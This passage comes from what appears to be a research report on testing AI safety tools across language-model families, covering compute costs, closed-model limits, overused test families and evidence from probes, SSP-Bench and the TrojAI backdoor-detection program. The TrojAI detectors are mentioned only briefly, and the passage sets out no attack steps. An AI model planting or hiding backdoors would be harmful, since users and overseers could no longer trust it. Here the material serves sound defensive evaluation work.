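The results also show why a panel needs several sizes from each family. On the new safety questions, the share of safe answers fell from 93.8% for the smallest Gemma 3 model to 85.5% for the largest. On older, fixed safety tests, the two models were only 1.1 points apart.

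### Costs and worn-out test families

The final test takes little computing for a small tool such as a probe. In the example with six families, the developer trains 46 versions of each tool during development and validation, or 92 in total. The final test adds eight more, one of each tool for each of the four test models. Labeling takes more work, since refitting alone requires 2,000 labeled answers from the test models. A developer with the resources for a thorough search on one family can usually test the best version on another.

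Training methods require much more computing. Zhao and colleagues needed eight accelerators for about 16 hours to train one model with 1.2 billion parameters. A model with 3 billion needed 16 accelerators for about three days, roughly nine times as much computing. They therefore tried only 13 of their 20 configurations at the larger size, most with a single random seed. Da Silva and colleagues tested each function vector on only 50 words, partly because their computing was also limited.

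Closed models are a harder limit. Outsiders can test a guard model or a self-reminder on GPT-5 through its public interface, but they can't read the activations that a probe needs, so Da Silva and colleagues had to restrict their study to open models. A company can test probes on its own closed model and on open models, but not on a competitor's closed model. TrojAI's arrangement could help if the roles were reversed, so that outside developers submitted a finished recipe and the company ran it on its own model and returned only the scores. The company would have to be willing to publish bad results too.

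Test families also become less reliable when a team uses them to choose between versions of a tool. Suppose a team tries ten versions on the same two test families and publishes the best. With the spreads from the earlier invented example, the best version would score 6.3 points above the average version on those families, but only 3.4 points above it on a new family. The test families have then served as validation families, even if the team never trained anything on them.

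A model family can also become a less reliable test through repeated use by the whole research field. Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models appear in a large share of the studies described so far. A developer who has never run a tool on Llama may still have chosen its basic design because it worked on Llama in someone else's paper. SSP-Bench can generate new questions to replace overused ones, but a new family becomes available only when a company trains one. It therefore makes sense to keep a few families in reserve and to repeat the final test when an unrelated family appears.

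### Which practices improve transfer?

Holding out a family, reporting the worst case, tuning the baseline equally and naming the type of transfer show whether a tool transfers but don't improve it. Only the practices that use several models during development can improve it, and the evidence for them is thinner.

Bakker and Louizos provide the most direct evidence. Probes chosen by their scores on other development models beat the average of all available probes in all nine main tests of predicting correct answers or unsafe responses. The gains ranged from 0.1 to 5.3 points of AUROC, though the largest is quite uncertain. Selection helped little where transfer was already almost perfect.

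SSP-Bench offers similar evidence for test questions. Deniz and colleagues chose questions using an evaluation panel of models, then used a separate testing panel to compare them with random selections from the same pool. They scored each set from 0 to 1 by how well it distinguished between models and how consistently it ranked them. The chosen safety questions scored 0.95 and the random ones 0.90. For factual questions, the scores were 0.86 and 0.84. Questions chosen with one panel thus remained useful on other models, although a benchmark is not a safety tool and the two panels shared some model families.

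In TrojAI, some teams' detectors worked on a wider range of models with each round. Reese and colleagues had expected this because the teams saw more kinds of models as the program went on. But the teams also had more time and experience, so the greater variety of models may not be the main cause.

Practices that only reveal a failure are still useful when someone acts on the result. In the example with six families, the final test doesn't improve the probe on family F, but people who use a model from that family learn from it that they should search for new settings or use the baseline instead.
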